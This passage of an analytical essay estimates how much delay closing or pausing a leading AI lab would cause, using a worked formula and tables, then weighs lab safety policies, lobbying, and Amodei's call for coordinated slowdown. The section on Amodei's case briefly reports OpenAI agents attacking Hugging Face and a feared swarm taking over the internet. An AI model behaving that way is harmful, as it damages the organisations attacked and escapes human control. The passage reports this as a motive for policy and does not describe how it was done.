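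Losing a competitor could slow the other labs down. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It must have trained most of that model before Google's launch, so the episode is better evidence that competition speeds up releases than that it speeds up research. The pressure would ease only a little as long as several strong rivals remained, and one of them might spend more to try to take the leader's place.

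### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has measured how these effects add up, but a simple calculation shows which of them matter most. All its figures are assumptions. In this scenario, the leading lab closes when the runner-up is two months behind. The leader had supplied a quarter of the field's progress, and its rivals replace half of that using the resources it frees.

At first, losing the leader sets the frontier back by two months. If the leader's last model stays in use, the frontier instead stands still until the runner-up catches up. The field then moves at 87.5% of its old speed, which is the 75% that remains plus the 12.5% that rivals make up. At that speed, work that used to take two years takes 27.4 months, about 3.4 months longer.

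To reach the level that the leader would have reached in two years, the runner-up has 26 months' work to do instead of 24. That takes it 29.7 months, so the whole delay is about 5.7 months. In general:

delay = (24 + lag) / (1 − share × (1 − part made up)) − 24

The lag and the delay are in months, and the share is the part of the field's progress that the leader supplied. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

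| Assumption changed | Speed of the field afterwards | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5.7 months |
| Rivals make up everything | 100% | 2.0 months |
| Rivals make up nothing | 75% | 10.7 months |
| Rivals make up nothing and slow down by a tenth | 67.5% | 14.5 months |
| The leader supplied 10% of progress | 95% | 3.4 months |
| The leader supplied 40% of progress | 80% | 8.5 months |
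| The runner-up is six months behind | 87.5% | 10.3 months |

The lag is the best documented of these assumptions, but for American labs it is probably the least important because it is short. How rivals react matters most. The delay ranges from two months if they make up all the lost work to more than 14 months if they slow down.

The leader's share of progress is also hard to estimate, because a lab with a quarter of the chips or researchers doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. If four labs are solving the same problems in secret, the field loses very little when one stops, since the other three would have found the same answers. The delay is then close to the initial two months, and a lab in fourth place could close without any visible effect. If the labs work on different problems and learn from each other, the departing lab's share of progress could be larger than its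 size suggests.

The calculation also assumes rivals make up their half immediately. If they need six months to rent the chips and hire the staff, the delay rises from 5.7 to 6.6 months. Finally, it assumes the field would otherwise have progressed at a steady pace. The nonprofit METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps with the work. If the whole field speeds up, each month of delay represents more progress, but rivals can also make the same amount of progress in fewer months.

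A lab that stops only part of its work has a much smaller effect. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers continue their other work, so the company itself makes up for most of the lost progress.

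### One researcher, one lab or several labs

The six conditions that decide how much replacement to expect give different answers depending on who leaves:

| Condition | One researcher | One leading lab | Several leading labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Many applicants, though few have trained a frontier model | Little, until rivals take over the lab's chips | Too little to absorb so much at once |
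| Switching costs | A successor needs months to learn the project | Most customers can move within months | Customers have to accept weaker models |
| Willing and independent substitutes | Many | A few, which learn from each other | Mainly labs that have so far followed |
| Assets that change hands | Her skills go to her next employer | Chips, staff and perhaps models go to rivals | Depends on whether the labs agree to leave chips idle |
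| Coordination | None, unless colleagues follow | None, unless rivals follow | Removes the closest substitutes |
| Time | Months | Months, perhaps a year | Probably more than a year |

An ordinary researcher at a large lab is probably close to fully replaceable after a year, as most workers in the German firms were. If she joins another lab, the field may lose only the work she would have done between jobs. The exceptions are people with a rare skill or an idea that nobody else is pursuing. They may not know they are exceptions, since the value of an idea is often clear only afterwards.

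A leading lab is only partly replaceable. Based on the figures above, its departure would delay a given level of capability by months, and most of its customers would hardly notice after a year. The value of that delay depends on what other people do with the time.

Several labs leaving together would delay progress much more than the same labs leaving separately. Suppose three labs that each supply a quarter of the field's progress all stop, and the remaining developers are seven months behind. Even if those developers make up half of the lost progress, the field moves at only 62.5% of its old speed and reaches the level expected in two years about 26 months late. Treating the three departures separately, at 5.7 months each, would give a total delay of only 17 months. Making up half is a generous assumption, since a few weaker developers would have to absorb three times as much as after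 a single departure. Export controls might also prevent Chinese developers from getting any of the American chips.

### Safety work, lobbying and warnings

Besides building models, a frontier AI lab develops safety methods, influences politics and issues public warnings. A successor that built equally capable models might do none of this other work, or more of it.

Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies helped shape AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Someone else might have written the first policy a year later, since Karnofsky developed the idea with METR and not inside Anthropic. But Anthropic's early adoption made it easier to ask other labs to do the same.

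The same influence can make other companies less careful. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use the fact that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. Publishing a report that admits high risk and then releasing the model sends a much weaker signal.

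Amodei describes a more direct way for good practice to spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance. If Amodei is right, this influence would be lost if the lab closed, although a lab wouldn't need to be in first place to have it.

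It is less clear that a lab has to keep building more powerful models to do safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. A lab that stopped training new models could keep studying the ones it has. Its results would slowly become less relevant as other companies' models improved, and it would have less revenue to fund the research. The argument in Anthropic's policy therefore has some force over several years, but much less over one year.

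A successor might also lobby for different laws. Amodei wants Congress to require independent testing of AI models, and he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. Anthropic has given money to a political group that supports AI regulation, whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund one that campaigns against state AI laws. If Anthropic disappeared, politicians might therefore hear less support for strict rules. But they might also hear fewer companies known for caution argue that AI development must continue.

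Warnings are more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to make them. David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, questioned Amodei's motives when Amodei called for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It is harder to question the motives of someone who gives up a job. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), says that safety concerns became mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and posted a warning. Anthropic could easily hire someone to do Coxon's research, but his successor would not reproduce the effect of his resignation. News of AI systems breaking into real companies was spreading at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the shift in opinion was due to him.

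### Amodei's case for slowing together

If several labs together are much harder to replace than one, a lab that wants AI development to slow should try to persuade the others to slow down too. Amodei made this case in a September essay. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

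Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November Amodei also proposed a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

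This plan fits the evidence on replacement better than a choice between carrying on and closing. A lab that slows down along with its closest rivals loses few customers to them and keeps its chips and staff. Rivals also responded well at first. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too and said that OpenAI need not wait for new laws, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported a slower pace. But agreeing in public is easy, and none of them committed to a particular speed.

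In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the AI industry decide how to slow down. He agrees that the race for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf argues that governments should set the rules because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead, while regulation changes what is profitable for every company.

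Outsiders also find it hard to check a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it postponed, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Evaluators inside the labs are supposed to do this checking, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without reliable checks, each lab may suspect that the others are still training at full speed, which again gives it a reason not to slow down.

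Governments have been less welcoming of a slowdown than the companies have. Romero writes that President Trump rejected one and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but this does not commit either of them to slowing down.

Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it would gain too little time. He estimates that even a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

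Either amount of time would be hard to gain without China's cooperation. If every American lab stopped, Chinese developers would reach the same level in about seven months, going by their average lag. They might take longer if they had fewer American models to learn from and lacked the advanced chips that Amodei wants to keep from them, but the United States could not count on gaining two years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

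Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is a claim about replacement. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, evidence that Anthropic is hard to replace would not change his mind, because he would want to continue even if nobody else could take the company's place.
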